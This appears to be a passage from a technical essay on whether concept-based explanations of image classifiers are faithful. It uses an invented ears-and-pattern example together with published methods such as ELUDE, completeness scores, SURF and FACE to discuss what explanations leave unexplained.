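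An explanation that helps people may still be unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words in a text when its answer is right and random punctuation marks when its answer is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would have nothing to do with how the system reached its answers.

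Accuracy compares an answer with the truth, while faithfulness compares an explanation with the classifier. In the invented example, the ears match the label for 90% of pictures and the classifier's decision for about 90%. The two figures are close only because the classifier is nearly always right about ordinary pictures. After the shift, the ears still match the label 90% of the time, but they match the classifier's decision far less often.

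Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using correct labels to test faithfulness, since an explanation should account for a classifier's mistakes as well as its successes. The ear explanation does worse on the mistakes, matching the classifier's answer on only about 60% of the ordinary pictures that the classifier gets wrong.

An explanation can also match a classifier's outputs without describing how the classifier produces them. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, which requires the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires the same internal steps. Many tests don't separate the two because they assume that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identify but don't defend. It fails in the ear example, where a classifier that ignored the ears would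 make the same decision as the real one on 98% of ordinary pictures.

Finding a concept inside a network doesn't prove the network uses it. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) cites an experiment on BERT, a language model whose internal numbers carry information about parts of speech. When researchers removed that information, the model predicted words almost as well as before.

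Premise 3 requires an explanation to mention what produced the decision. A high rate of agreement on ordinary pictures can't show that an explanation does this.

### Wrong somewhere, or faithful to a degree

In the Reddit thread with andrew_ilyas, a reader asked whether an explanation that is unfaithful 10% of the time is still worthwhile. Rudin (2018) had already argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that it is not, at least where the stakes are high. She argues that "explanations must be wrong" because an explanation that matched everything a model computes would equal the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and people who can't tell when it is wrong can trust neither the explanation nor the model.

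Her argument succeeds against explanations offered as complete replacements for the classifier, but it doesn't show that every partial explanation is false. "Pointy ears add 2.2 points to the cat score" is true of the invented classifier for every picture, including the attacked ones, although it omits the pattern. "It goes by the ears" is false because it implies that nothing else matters much. Premise 3 rules out both statements, while requiring explanations to be true rules out only the second.

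The ear explanation's worst errors may be among the 90% of pictures where the ears and the classifier agree. For more than nine in ten of those, the classifier would have given the same answer if the ears had been different, but nobody notices the error. In the 10% where they disagree, a user who sees a floppy-eared animal labelled "cat" can tell that the explanation has failed.

Rudin considers this kind of error more important than imperfect agreement. Her example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica built a simple model of its scores that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so a model that uses race can approximate one that uses only age and criminal history. Rudin proposes calling such models "summaries of predictions"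 instead of explanations, a name that would also suit "it goes by the ears".

*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) replies to Rudin quantitatively by turning explanations into predictors and comparing these with the original model. The gap was small on the datasets tested, which suggests that users of an opaque model with explanations need not give up much. But the paper acknowledges that a predictor built from an unfaithful explanation could score well for the wrong reasons. For example, the ears agree with the classifier's output 88% of the time even though the classifier ignores them.

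Jacovi and Goldberg accept that a simplified explanation has to be wrong somewhere. They call a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and object to the habit of rejecting explanation methods because of single counterexamples. They would instead measure faithfulness by degree and ask whether an explanation is faithful enough to be useful. The degree could vary between models and tasks, or between regions of the input space, such as groups of similar inputs.

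Adversarial examples make regions hard to grade. If an explanation worked for daylight photographs and failed at night, users could learn when to rely on it. But in the ear example, an ordinary picture and its shifted copy are so similar that almost any group of similar pictures would contain both kinds. A grade would have to depend on where a picture came from, especially on whether anyone had a motive to tamper with it.

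Jacovi and Goldberg describe a stricter test, based on the assumption that a model makes different decisions about similar inputs only if its reasoning differs. The explanations should therefore differ too, so an explanation that gives the same ears, whiskers and fur for a photograph and its adversarial copy fails the test. They consider the assumption more useful for disproving faithfulness than for proving it, since a proof would mean checking an enormous number of inputs.

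### Explanations as idealised models

Scientists often explain things with models that they know to be false in some respects. Fleisher (2022), in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*, uses this to defend explanations that don't match the classifier perfectly. He accepts that explanation models compute a different function from the original model and reproduce its outputs imperfectly, but he rejects the argument that they therefore probably don't provide much understanding.

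His main example is the ideal gas law, PV = nRT, which relates a gas's pressure and volume to its quantity (n) and temperature. The law treats molecules as if they didn't interact. They do, but their interactions make almost no difference at low pressure and high temperature, and physicists know roughly where the law stops working. Someone who learns the law still understands something about gases.

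Fleisher argues that LIME, a popular explanation method, can idealise in the same way. LIME makes many small changes to one input, records how the classifier responds, and fits a weighted sum to the responses. According to Fleisher, the resulting explanation shares three benefits with idealised models: it is simple enough to grasp, it marks some features as unimportant by setting their influence to zero, and it isolates the causal pattern that interests the user.

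Omitting a non-robust feature is probably harmless when the feature has little effect on ordinary pictures, just as the gas law can leave out the interactions between molecules at low pressure. Suppose the 400 pixels in the invented example averaged only 0.01 times the label, a tenth of the original value. The best score would then be 2.2r + 0.4n, with n averaging just 0.2 times the label. The ears would determine the classification of practically every ordinary picture, so "it goes by the ears" would be an excellent explanation.

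Even then, an adversary who shifted each pixel by 0.4 against the label would reduce the agreement from almost 100% to about 11%. The idealisation therefore holds only if nobody coordinates the changes to the pixels. Shifts of the same size with random signs would typically move n by about 0.4 instead of 8 and would change almost no decisions.

In the original version of the example, the pattern is the main cause of the classifier's decisions about ordinary pictures, so an explanation that omits it is nothing like the gas law. In the weak version, changing the pattern could change the decision, but the decision doesn't otherwise depend on it. Real classifiers could resemble either version.

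One part of Fleisher's defence applies poorly to non-robust features. He grants that LIME may present a feature as unimportant even though a large enough change to it would alter the decision. He thinks this is acceptable because users mostly care about small changes. For example, a loan applicant would rather hear about a small increase in income than an enormous change in past borrowing. But small changes to a non-robust feature can alter the decision, so users' interest in small changes can't justify omitting it. The omission could be justified only by the fact that small changes rarely combine in the harmful way by chance.

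Sullivan (2024), in *SIDEs*, objects that Fleisher shows that explanation methods aim at idealisation, but not that they achieve it. She contrasts the gas law with a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution. To save computing time, the model treated nitrogen from roads as spreading only five kilometres and nitrogen from farms as spreading much further. It therefore attributed too much of the pollution to farms and too little to roads. The ear weight of 8.6 misplaces credit in the same way.

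In the kind of idealisation Sullivan examines, a model may distort only what makes no difference to the result. One of several rules she proposes for testing this requires the explanation and the classifier to give the same output for every input, which the ear explanation fails. A looser version requires only that they agree with a probability above some threshold, and the ear explanation would pass at 85%. Sullivan thinks even 80% may be too low if users want to know what actually caused a decision.

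Her elimination rule applies to single decisions and requires the classifier to give the same answer after someone removes any of the features that the explanation treats as irrelevant. If one sets all 400 pixels of the original pattern to zero, the classifier keeps its answer for 90% of ordinary pictures. But the rule also permits removing only some of these pixels. If one deleted just the pixels with positive values from a picture of a cat, the remaining ones would lower n to about −7, and the answer would change for almost every cat picture. Kumar and Ahuja would distrust this test, because a picture with features deleted may be unlike anything the classifier normally receives, so the classifier's answer may mean little.

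Fleisher and Sullivan may also have different kinds of understanding in mind. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (2026) argues that such explanations can help people grasp how things in a domain are connected, even if only probabilistically. It denies that this is enough to understand why the model behaves as it does. On stricter views, that requires knowing how the model works. Learning that pointy ears usually go with the answer "cat" gives the weaker kind of understanding.

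### What the explanation is for

Omitting the pattern may be harmless for someone who only wants to predict the classifier's answers on more photographs from the same source. The ear explanation gives the right answer nine times out of ten, and few users could compute anything better in their heads. But users need to know that it is a rule of thumb. Sullivan points out that the gas law succeeds partly because its users know enough physics to see where it idealises, whereas many people given explanations of AI systems know little about how those systems work.

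The same omission misleads someone looking for faults, even when there is no adversary. Suppose a new camera's processing lowers each of the 400 pixels by 0.2, in photographs of cats and dogs alike. The classifier will now label about 93% of cats as dogs. An engineer who believes that it relies on the ears will examine the ears in these photographs and find nothing wrong with them.

The classifier's accuracy was a better clue, and it was available before the camera changed. The ears match the label only 90% of the time, but the classifier was 98.8% accurate, so it must have been using something else. This comparison can show that an explanation has left something out, but not what it left out.

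People entitled to the reason for a decision are in a similar position to the engineer. Fleisher himself says that a bank should cite low income as the reason for refusing an applicant only if low income drove the decision. He doesn't think it would be enough for the explanation to predict the refusal correctly.

Guaranteeing how a classifier behaves under attack is the most demanding purpose, because an average over pictures is no help when an adversary chooses the picture. The non-robust features are what the adversary will use, so the guarantee has to take them into account. It need not describe them, however. If the adversary can shift each pixel by at most 0.2, the pattern can change the invented classifier's score by at most 4 × 4 = 16 points. Any picture with a score above 16 will keep the answer "cat" as long as its ears stay the same, and one can say so without knowing what the pattern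 looks like. (Only about 7% of cats score that high, so the guarantee would be a weak one.)

*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) proposes a definition that makes the purpose explicit. An explanation is faithful relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance if it predicts the effects of those interventions to within that tolerance. For the ear explanation, the intervention could be "flip the ears". The explanation predicts that the answer will change every time, but the answer changes about 7% of the time, so the explanation fails even if the pattern it describes is real.

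The definition also requires that the model was trained on, or adjusted for, the altered states that the interventions produce. An ordinarily trained classifier has not been trained on adversarial changes, so no explanation of it could count as faithful with respect to them. This condition may be a reasonable warning about how the classifier behaves on adversarially changed pictures. But an attacker can still use such pictures, and a user who needs protection from attacks still has to know how the classifier will respond to them.

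Premise 3 is therefore too strong as a general rule. A more defensible version would require an explanation to account for everything that matters for its purpose. The 2019 argument would then still apply to anyone who wants a guarantee against attacks, or who wants to know what actually caused a decision that rested on a non-robust feature, but not to someone who wants a rough prediction of ordinary behaviour and knows that it is rough.

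### When a few concepts are enough

A recent alternative to premise 3 requires only that the named concepts be sufficient for the decision. Canizales and colleagues look for the smallest sets of concepts that preserve a classifier's answer when they erase all the other concepts in a fixed vocabulary from the latent representation. "Harbour" alone was enough for some correctly classified pictures of ships, and "forest" alone was enough for some pictures of deer. They also look for the smallest sets whose erasure changes the answer.

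Under the full definition used by Canizales and colleagues, a sufficient set of concepts preserves the classifier's answer whichever of the other concepts are erased, much as in Sullivan's elimination rule. Checking every combination would take far too long, so they erase all the others at once. If the classifier keeps its original answer, right or wrong, they assume that restoring erased concepts would not change it. When they tested this assumption by restoring up to ten random concepts, the classifier kept its original answer in 53% to 99% of the checks, depending on the classifier and the group of pictures. Many of the sets therefore preserve the answer in most, but not all, of the combinations tested.

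A more serious question for premise 3 is what happens to content that has no name in the vocabulary. The erasure method that Canizales and colleagues introduce, called Ortho, changes a latent representation z into

z − C G⁺ (Cᵀz − t)

The columns of C are the directions of the named concepts. The list t contains the strength each concept should have afterwards, which is 0 for an erased concept and its old value for the others. G⁺ corrects for overlap between the directions. The expression after the minus sign begins with C, so the method can subtract only combinations of the named directions and leaves everything at right angles to all of them unchanged.

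Erasing every named concept can leave much of a representation untouched. Canizales and colleagues erase concepts in the representation space of CLIP, which has 512 dimensions, and for CLIP itself they use a vocabulary of 150 concepts. Those concepts can span at most 150 dimensions, so erasing all of them leaves at least 362 untouched.

This affects what "sufficient" means. In an invented example, a classifier answers "cat" when the evidence exceeds 5 points, and a picture has 2 points from ears, 1 from fur and 4 from an unnamed pattern. Erasing the fur leaves 6 points, and the answer is still "cat". Erasing the ears as well leaves 4, and the answer changes. The smallest sufficient set of named features is therefore "ears". But the ears supply 2 of the more than 5 points required, so they are sufficient only together with the pattern, which the explanation doesn't mention.

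As a safeguard, Canizales and colleagues leave out pictures whose classification stays the same when every named concept is erased, since the unnamed content is then enough by itself. When they chose the vocabulary for CLIP, at most 25% of the pictures kept their classification under each erasure method. The safeguard removes the clearest failures, but it also limits the reported explanations to pictures where named concepts make a difference. The invented cat would still be included, even though the pattern supplies most of the evidence.

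Canizales and colleagues also use SpLiCE, which is a stricter test because it rebuilds the whole representation from a few named concepts and discards the rest. For the network VGG19, the rebuilt representation often led to a different answer before they had erased any concepts, and they stopped using SpLiCE for that network. Unnamed features may not be the only reason the answer changed, because SpLiCE deliberately keeps few concepts and the translation between VGG19's 4,096 numbers and CLIP's 512 was poor.

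For CLIP and the ResNet18 networks, SpLiCE did yield sufficient sets for some pictures, meaning that a handful of named directions reproduced the answer without the rest of the representation. It is less certain that the directions mean what their names suggest. For example, one of the most widely applicable explanations for CLIP's answer "ship" included "sausage" along with "boat", "wreck" and "sea".

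## Explanations with a stated remainder

If a faithful explanation may leave something out, its reader needs to know how much. Some methods therefore add an entry for whatever the named concepts fail to cover:

score = contributions of named concepts + remainder

For the invented cat picture with a score of 10, the entries would be whiskers 4, ears 3, fur 2 and remainder 1. The entries always add up to the score, because the remainder is defined as the score minus the other entries. The usefulness of such an explanation depends on what the reader learns about the remainder.

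### Splitting a class into concepts and a residual

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Basis Decomposition for Visual Explanation*, split up the last layer of a network, which computes a class score by multiplying the latent representation a by a list of weights w. They write the weights as

w = s₁q₁ + … + sₙqₙ + r

Each *q* is the direction of a concept, each *s* is the amount of that concept in the class, and *r* is the residual. Multiplying both sides by *a* expresses the score as a sum of concept contributions, a residual contribution and a constant.

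Zhou and colleagues get the directions from a collection of pictures in which people have outlined objects and their parts. For each of 660 concepts, they train a linear detector on the latent representation and use its weights as the direction. They build up each class one concept at a time, adding whichever concept shrinks the residual most. They allow only positive amounts because people find negative ones, such as "minus sofa", hard to interpret.

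For one picture that a network classified as a topiary garden, the largest contributions were hedge (21.0%), palm (7.6%) and tail (6.6%), and the residual was 46.0%. For a living room, wall contributed 24.8% and the residual was 40.2%. Both pictures were better than average. With all 660 concepts available, the mean residual for a ResNet-50 that recognises scenes was 65.9%. (Ramaswamy and colleagues later quoted this figure as the share that the method explains, but Zhou and colleagues report it as the share left over.)

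Zhou and colleagues add that the residual might not approach zero even with a vast dictionary, since decisions may depend on visual features that match no natural human concept. A residual of 65.9% doesn't prove that such features exist, because it also contains every ordinary concept that nobody outlined.

### Labelled attributes first, the rest afterwards

Ramaswamy and colleagues fit their explanation to the classifier's answers instead of its weights. Their method, ELUDE, needs photographs in which people have marked which attributes are present, such as sky, floor or bed. It computes class scores as

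W · A(x) + V · U · h(x)

where A(x) lists the attributes of picture x as ones and zeros, and h(x) is the network's latent representation. U condenses that representation into a few numbers, and V turns those numbers into class scores. The fitting has two steps:

1. Choose W so that the attributes alone predict the network's answers as well as possible. A penalty on the weights drops attributes that add little.
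2. Keep W fixed and choose U and V to correct the remaining errors.

Ramaswamy and colleagues fit the parts in this order because the latent representation contains everything the last layer uses. If they fitted both parts together, the unnamed part could copy the last layer, and the attributes would contribute nothing.

They applied ELUDE to a ResNet18 scene classifier, using about 20,000 photographs and 112 attributes. Their percentages are the share of test photographs for which the explanation and the network predict the same class. To set an upper limit, they fitted an unrestricted linear layer to the latent representations of the same photographs and measured how often its predictions matched the network's.

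When the network only had to tell indoor scenes from outdoor ones, an explanation using six attributes (sky, floor, tree, wall, building and ceiling) matched 95.7% of the network's answers, against an upper limit of 97.7%. With 16 scene categories, an explanation using 29 attributes matched 46.2%, against an upper limit of 78.0%. Adding four unnamed dimensions raised the match above 70%, and eight raised it above 75%.

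A ResNet18's latent representation has 512 dimensions, but a linear layer with 16 outputs can depend on at most 16 directions in it, so eight dimensions is half of the maximum. Ramaswamy and colleagues warn against declaring a model sufficiently interpretable just because its unlabelled part has few dimensions.

ELUDE also tests a concept bottleneck model, which identifies birds from labelled attributes such as wing colour. The attributes as marked by people matched only 29.4% of this model's answers, hardly more than the 26.6% for an ordinary ResNet18 trained on the same birds. Adding eight unnamed dimensions raised the match for the bottleneck model above 80%. The starting figure is probably low partly because ELUDE's attributes are either present or absent, while the model passes on graded values. Some of the remainder would then concern how strongly an attribute is present rather than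 a further attribute.

Other parts of the remainder could be named. The scene pictures that most strongly activated one unnamed dimension showed castle-like buildings. In the pictures at one end of another dimension, people eating stood out. In the bird model, one dimension responded most to roadrunners, a species that the attributes alone never identified. The label "roadrunner" would be correct for that dimension, but it would only repeat the classifier's answer.

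### Credit that belongs to the pattern

A high percentage for the named attributes doesn't show that the classifier uses them. Take the invented classifier that computes 2.2r + 4n from an ear feature r and a faint pattern n. On ordinary pictures, r has a variance of 1, n has a variance of 5, and their covariance is 1.6, because pointy ears usually come with a cat-like pattern. The variance of the score is

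2.2² × 1 + 4² × 5 + 2 × 2.2 × 4 × 1.6 = 4.8 + 80 + 28.2 = 113

The ears alone account for 4.8 of this, about 4%, and the pattern for 80. The other 28.2 arises because the two occur together, and the arithmetic doesn't assign it to either.

Fitting the score to the ears alone gives them a weight of 8.6, as in the earlier comparison of ear weights. The fitted ear term has a variance of 8.6², or about 74, so the ears "explain" 65% of the variance. Someone who fitted the pattern first would reach a very different result:

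| Method of division | Ears | Pattern | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fit the ears first | 65% | 35% | – |
| Fit the pattern first | 2% | 98% | – |
| Keep the classifier's own weights | 4% | 71% | 25% |

Fitting the named concepts first assigns all the shared credit to them, which makes the remainder as small as possible. The remainder is 4n − 6.4r, the part of the pattern's effect that cannot be predicted from the ears.

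ELUDE counts matching answers instead of variance, but its percentages have the same weakness. Predictions based on the ears match about 90% of the invented classifier's answers, although flipping the ears would change only about 7%. Predictions based on six attributes could match 95.7% of a scene network's answers even if the network responded mainly to a fine texture that often appears with sky. The network probably uses the sky itself to some extent, but the percentage can't establish that.

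Splitting the weights, as Zhou and colleagues do, avoids this problem if the concept directions are clean. The invented classifier has weights (2.2, 4). If the ear direction is (1, 0), the method gives the ears their correct weight of 2.2 and leaves a residual of (0, 4), which is 88% as long as the full weight vector.

But a detector trained on ordinary pictures may learn to use the pattern as a clue to the ears, especially where the network's own ear signal is noisy. If the learned direction were (0.8, 0.6), the method would give "ears" a weight of 4.2, and the remainder would be only 41% as long as the full list. The remainder would have shrunk because the concept had become less accurate, with no change to the classifier.

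### Completeness and the errors that bound it

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, proposed a score for a whole set of concepts:

completeness = (best accuracy from the concepts − chance) / (accuracy of the classifier − chance)

The best accuracy achievable from the concept values is estimated by training a small network to turn them back into a latent representation, which then passes through the classifier's remaining layers. A set of concepts scores 1 if it leads to the correct label as often as the full classifier does, and 0 if it does no better than guessing.

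For the invented classifier, the ears alone give 90% accuracy, so their completeness is (90 − 50) / (98.8 − 50), or about 0.82. The small network can do this by filling in a typical cat pattern whenever the ears are pointy.

Yeh and colleagues give an example with the opposite result, in which a model reports whether an odd number of concepts is present. Each concept is present half the time, independently of the others. Someone who knows all but one of the concepts can only guess the model's answer, so the completeness of the known concepts is 0, even though the model uses them all. Completeness therefore measures how well the model's answers can be recovered from a set of concepts, and it may be far higher or lower than the set's share of the computation.

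Yeh and colleagues divide the credit among concepts by averaging how much each one adds to completeness over every possible order of adding them. This gives the ears about 0.42 and the pattern 0.58. The result no longer depends on which concept comes first, but it still makes the ears look much more important than they are, since flipping them would change only 7% of decisions.

In *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022) advise users to label more concepts when completeness is too low, but a score of 0.82 might not prompt anyone to do so.

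Kůr and colleagues measure completeness against the classifier's outputs instead of the correct labels. In their set-up, an encoder turns the latent representation into concept values, and a decoder turns those values back into an approximate latent representation. They define three errors, each a root mean square over a chosen collection of pictures:

- The **reconstruction error** is the distance between the latent representation and its approximation.
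- The **fidelity error** is the distance between the classifier's output and the output that its head computes from the approximation.
- The **completeness error** is the smallest distance from the classifier's output that any function of the concept values could achieve.

They prove that

completeness error ≤ fidelity error ≤ L × reconstruction error

The completeness error can't exceed the fidelity error, because decoding the concepts and then applying the head is one of the functions allowed in measuring completeness. The fidelity error can't exceed L times the reconstruction error, where L is the largest factor by which the head can magnify a difference between two latent representations. For a single linear score, L is the length of the weight vector.

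In the invented classifier, the latent representation is (r, n) and L is √(2.2² + 4²), or about 4.6. Suppose the ears are the only concept. One decoder might ignore the pattern and return (r, 0), while another fills in the pattern that usually accompanies such ears and returns (r, 1.6r):

| Decoder returns | Completeness error | Fidelity error | L × reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (r, 0) | 6.2 | 8.9 | 10.2 |
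| (r, 1.6r) | 6.2 | 6.2 | 7.1 |

The completeness error is the same in both rows because the ears carry the same information regardless of the decoder. The decoder that fills in the pattern does as well as possible on ordinary pictures.

Kůr and colleagues tested the bounds on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, using five ways of finding concepts and 5, 25 or 50 concepts at a time. The fidelity error was about a quarter of the bound just before the last layer and about a tenth one stage earlier. The reconstruction error is therefore a safe but very cautious guide to how far the outputs may be off. Fitting a new head to the concept values reduced the error by at most about 9%, which suggests that most of the missing information was absent from the concepts rather than badly decoded.

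### An average and a single altered picture

All three errors are averages over a collection of pictures, so they can be small even when the error on a particular picture is large. For example, a pointy-eared cat with n = 2 has a score of 2.2 + 8 = 10.2. An explanation that uses the ears and the filled-in pattern predicts 8.6, an error of 1.6. If an adversary lowers n to −2, the score falls to −5.8 and the classifier outputs "dog". The explanation still predicts 8.6, so its error is now 14.4.

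If one picture in a million were like this, the mean squared error would rise by less than 0.0002 from about 39, too little to notice in a published figure.

Measuring the average on altered pictures doesn't solve the problem if someone refits the explanation to those pictures. *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* (2024) derives a formula for the main term of Yeh and colleagues' score when the concept and the classifier each have only two values.

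 In the symmetrical ear example, the formula in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations* comes down to

½ + ½ · |2p − 1|

where p is the share of pictures on which the ears and the classifier agree. On ordinary pictures p is 90%, and the formula gives 90%. On the shifted pictures p is only 17%, but the formula gives 83%, because it allows pointy ears to stand for "dog". On an equal mixture of both, it gives 53%. The ears look nearly complete for either collection and almost useless for the two together.

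The inequality behind Kůr and colleagues' bound also holds for each picture separately, and this version is more useful. For the ordinary cat, the network computed (1, 2) and the decoder returns (1, 1.6). The reconstruction error is 0.4, so the explanation can be off by at most 1.8 points. For the altered cat, the network computed (1, −2), the reconstruction error is 3.6, and the bound rises to 16.4 points. A user who saw the bound for each picture would have reason to distrust the explanation of the altered one.

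### Complete directions that nobody can name

Methods that discover concepts automatically can reach perfect completeness without finding anything a person would recognise. In the invented classifier, a single direction proportional to (2.2, 4) recovers every score exactly, because it is the cat score. The pictures with the highest values would nearly all show pointy-eared cats, so a user might well call the direction "pointy ears". Its completeness error would be 0 even though it would mostly measure the pattern.

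Yeh and colleagues write that if a set of concepts is very complete but makes no sense to people, the network may be relying on concepts that are hard to explain. They add a term to their method that favours directions whose closest image patches resemble one another. In a test with artificial pictures, where five simple shapes determined the labels, people identified all five shapes from the method's patches and three from ACE's. This is good evidence that the method can find visible shapes but, like the tests of ACE, it can't show whether the network also responds to something in the same patches that people can't see.

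Some methods reach completeness by counting the remainder as a concept. According to Kumar and Ahuja, three of the methods they tested (ICE, MCD and HU-MCD) satisfy their completeness criteria this way, although nobody can meaningfully show the remainder to a user. Kůr and colleagues state that their guarantees concern the outputs, and that the meaning of the concepts needs a separate evaluation.

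### Checking the measures with random concepts

Many researchers test concepts by deleting them and measuring how much the classifier's accuracy drops. They may grey out part of the picture, fill it with plausible background, or set a number inside the network to zero. Kumar and Ahuja object that nobody knows whether such a step removes the whole concept and nothing else. They also object that deletion produces unfamiliar inputs, which is true even for the invented classifier. Setting n to 0 to delete the pattern puts it two standard deviations from both the average cat and the average dog, even though 0 seems neutral.

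Kumar and Ahuja also object to complicated surrogates. In their test, the surrogate that Yeh and colleagues use has about a million adjustable weights and needs about 205 million arithmetic operations per picture. Kumar and Ahuja's own measure, SURF, uses a simple weighted sum of the concepts, which takes about 200 operations.

They compared the measures on a ResNet-50 that sorts photographs into the classes of the Caltech-101 collection. They began with the perfect explanation and the random weights described earlier, then randomised the concept directions too. A sound measure's error should be zero for the perfect explanation and rise with each randomisation. The table shows the gap between the class probabilities of the surrogate and the network, from 0 (identical) to 1. If the network gives cat 90% and dog 10%, and the surrogate gives 70% and 30%, the gap is 0.2.

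| Measure | Perfect explanation | Random weights | Random weights and directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogate of Yeh and colleagues | 0.865 | 0.865 | 0.125 |
| Surrogate from the ICE method | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.882 |
| SURF | 0.000 | 0.862 | 0.883 |

The ICE surrogate does not detect that the weights are random because it never uses them. The surrogate of Yeh and colleagues rates random concepts far better than perfect ones. A network of that size should in principle be able to recover the scores from a perfect explanation, so its training probably failed, and the rating reflects the training more than the explanation.

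Kumar and Ahuja then used SURF to compare seven methods on the same network, with five concepts for each class:

| Method | Gap in class probabilities | Same top class |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.195 | 99.2% |
| HU-MCD | 0.384 | 99.7% |
| MCD | 0.426 | 99.4% |
| ICE | 0.628 | 98.9% |
| CRAFT | 0.878 | 90.6% |
| Method of Yeh and colleagues | 0.882 | 6.3% |
| CDISCO | 0.932 | 0.2% |

The top four methods all match the classifier's answers almost perfectly, with practically no difference between them. However, ICE's probabilities are more than three times as far from the classifier's as the sparse autoencoder's are. In another test, on a network that estimates people's ages from photographs, the sparse autoencoder's explanation differed from the network's estimate by 3.67 years on average.

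Kumar and Ahuja conclude that none of the seven methods is faithful. Their conclusion covers only the last layer of a network and explanations that a reader would combine by simple addition. Most of the methods look for concepts in pictures of one class at a time, so they do badly when SURF applies those concepts to pictures of other classes. A user who only wants to know why a picture scored high for "cat" may care less about how the methods do on other classes.

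SURF also doesn't measure whether a concept means anything to people. It gives a perfect score when the explanation is the network's own last layer, which has one direction per class rather than a list of visual concepts. Kumar and Ahuja recommend pairing SURF with a separate test of interpretability.

### Concepts fitted to preserve the predictions

Many methods choose concepts that reconstruct the latent representation as closely as possible. The representation may nevertheless contain small differences that the head magnifies. Suppose the invented network stored the pattern as n/10 and gave it a weight of 40 instead of 4. Every score would be the same as before. The ears, with the usual pattern filled in, would now reconstruct about 98% of the variance in the latent representation and still miss the score by 6.2. (The bound of Kůr and colleagues still holds, because L rises to about 40.)

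Bhusal, Rampazzi and colleagues (2025), in *FACE*, respond to this problem by adding the predictions to what the method tries to preserve. FACE approximates a table A of latent representations, one row per picture, by a product UWᵀ with no negative entries. W contains the concepts, and U records how much of each concept a picture contains. FACE minimises

½ ‖A − UWᵀ‖² + λ · KL

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the class probabilities computed from UWᵀ are from those computed from A. It is 0 when the two are equal. The number λ sets how much weight the predictions get relative to the reconstruction.

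The divergence fell in every comparison that Bhusal and colleagues report. For a MobileNetV2 on ImageNet, it fell from 0.400 with the older method, CRAFT, to 0.221 with FACE. For a ResNet-34, it fell only from 0.240 to 0.220, while the reconstruction error rose from 0.451 to 0.497. In the "train" class, the network kept its correct answer for only 40% of the pictures after CRAFT's reconstruction, but for all of them after FACE's.

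A standard inequality limits the gap in class probabilities to √(KL/2). An average divergence of 0.221 therefore guarantees an average gap of at most 0.33, compared with 0.45 for a divergence of 0.400. The guarantee is tighter but still allows a large remainder, and it is again an average over unaltered pictures. Bhusal and colleagues also report better results on tests that delete and insert concepts, but Kumar and Ahuja's objections apply to those tests.

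A method can shrink the remainder by moving unnamed content into the concepts. In the invented network with the rescaled pattern, the direction that best reconstructs the latent representation lies close to the direction for ears. A penalty on changed predictions would pull it towards the pattern, which would shrink the remainder but make "ears" a less accurate label for the direction.

FACE may also find concepts that are visible but unexpected. To explain why a network recognised grey hair, CRAFT highlighted the hair, whereas FACE highlighted facial features. Bhusal and colleagues have not yet tested whether the added term makes concepts harder for people to understand. FACE currently works only with convolutional networks.

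### What to report about the remainder

The size of a remainder is informative only if the reader knows how it was measured. For the invented classifier, the share left over after "ears" is 35% if the ears come first and 98% if they come last, so an honest report would give both figures. It would also compare the remainder with the winning class's lead. A remainder of one point matters little when the cat score leads the dog score by four points, but it could decide the answer when the lead is half a point.

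An overall figure can hide large differences between classes. When Ramaswamy and colleagues explained the 16 scene categories by attributes alone, the explanation agreed with the network 46.2% of the time overall. Agreement was 99.0% on pictures the network classified as homes and hotels, 93.5% on those it classified as commercial buildings and towns, and 0% for seven other categories. One of those seven was "mountains, desert and sky", although the vocabulary contained both "mountain" and "sky". The researchers suspect that their photographs included too many homes and hotels.

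The contents of the remainder also matter, because a remainder of castles and people eating requires a longer list of words, while one that looks like noise may need a different remedy. It also helps to know whether the same remainder appears in other classifiers. The unnamed dimensions that Ramaswamy and colleagues fitted for the 16 categories helped explain 14 more detailed classifiers built on the same network, and did so better than random directions.

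Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, search an inner layer for the directions that contribute most to a prediction and draw a separate heat map for the residue, so that readers can look at it directly instead of seeing only a percentage. They also use the method on pictures altered to distort the explanation, to separate the original explanation from the part that the alteration added.

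The percentages above don't measure how far a small change to the picture can move the remainder. In the earlier version of the invented classifier, where the pattern is much weaker, the remainder is typically only 0.08 points, but the attack described there moves it by 3.2, more than the 2.2 points from the ears. A remainder consisting of castles could be much larger and hardly move under the same change.

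One can estimate this movement by attacking the remainder, which means searching for the permitted change that alters it most. The search gives only a lower bound on the largest possible movement, since a better attack might move the remainder further, but a mathematical bound can supply the upper limit. For the ordinary cat in the original example, the full entry would list 2.2 for the ears, 8 for the remainder, and up to 16 points of movement in the remainder if each pixel may change by 0.2. The cat's score is 10.2, so a reader can tell from this entry that the answer could change while the ears stay exactly the same.

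## Adding new words for what the classifier detects

Readers can learn from a stated remainder that something unnamed affects the score, and how far the score could move as a result. This doesn't help them find the unnamed thing in the next picture. If people lack a word for what the classifier detects, they could coin one.

In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) treat explaining AI systems in general as a communication problem, on the premise that humans and machines have different concepts. Some concepts belong only to people, some only to machines, and even those that look shared probably differ on closer inspection. They recommend new words (neologisms) both for human concepts that machines should learn and for machine concepts that people should learn.

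### A useful level of abstraction

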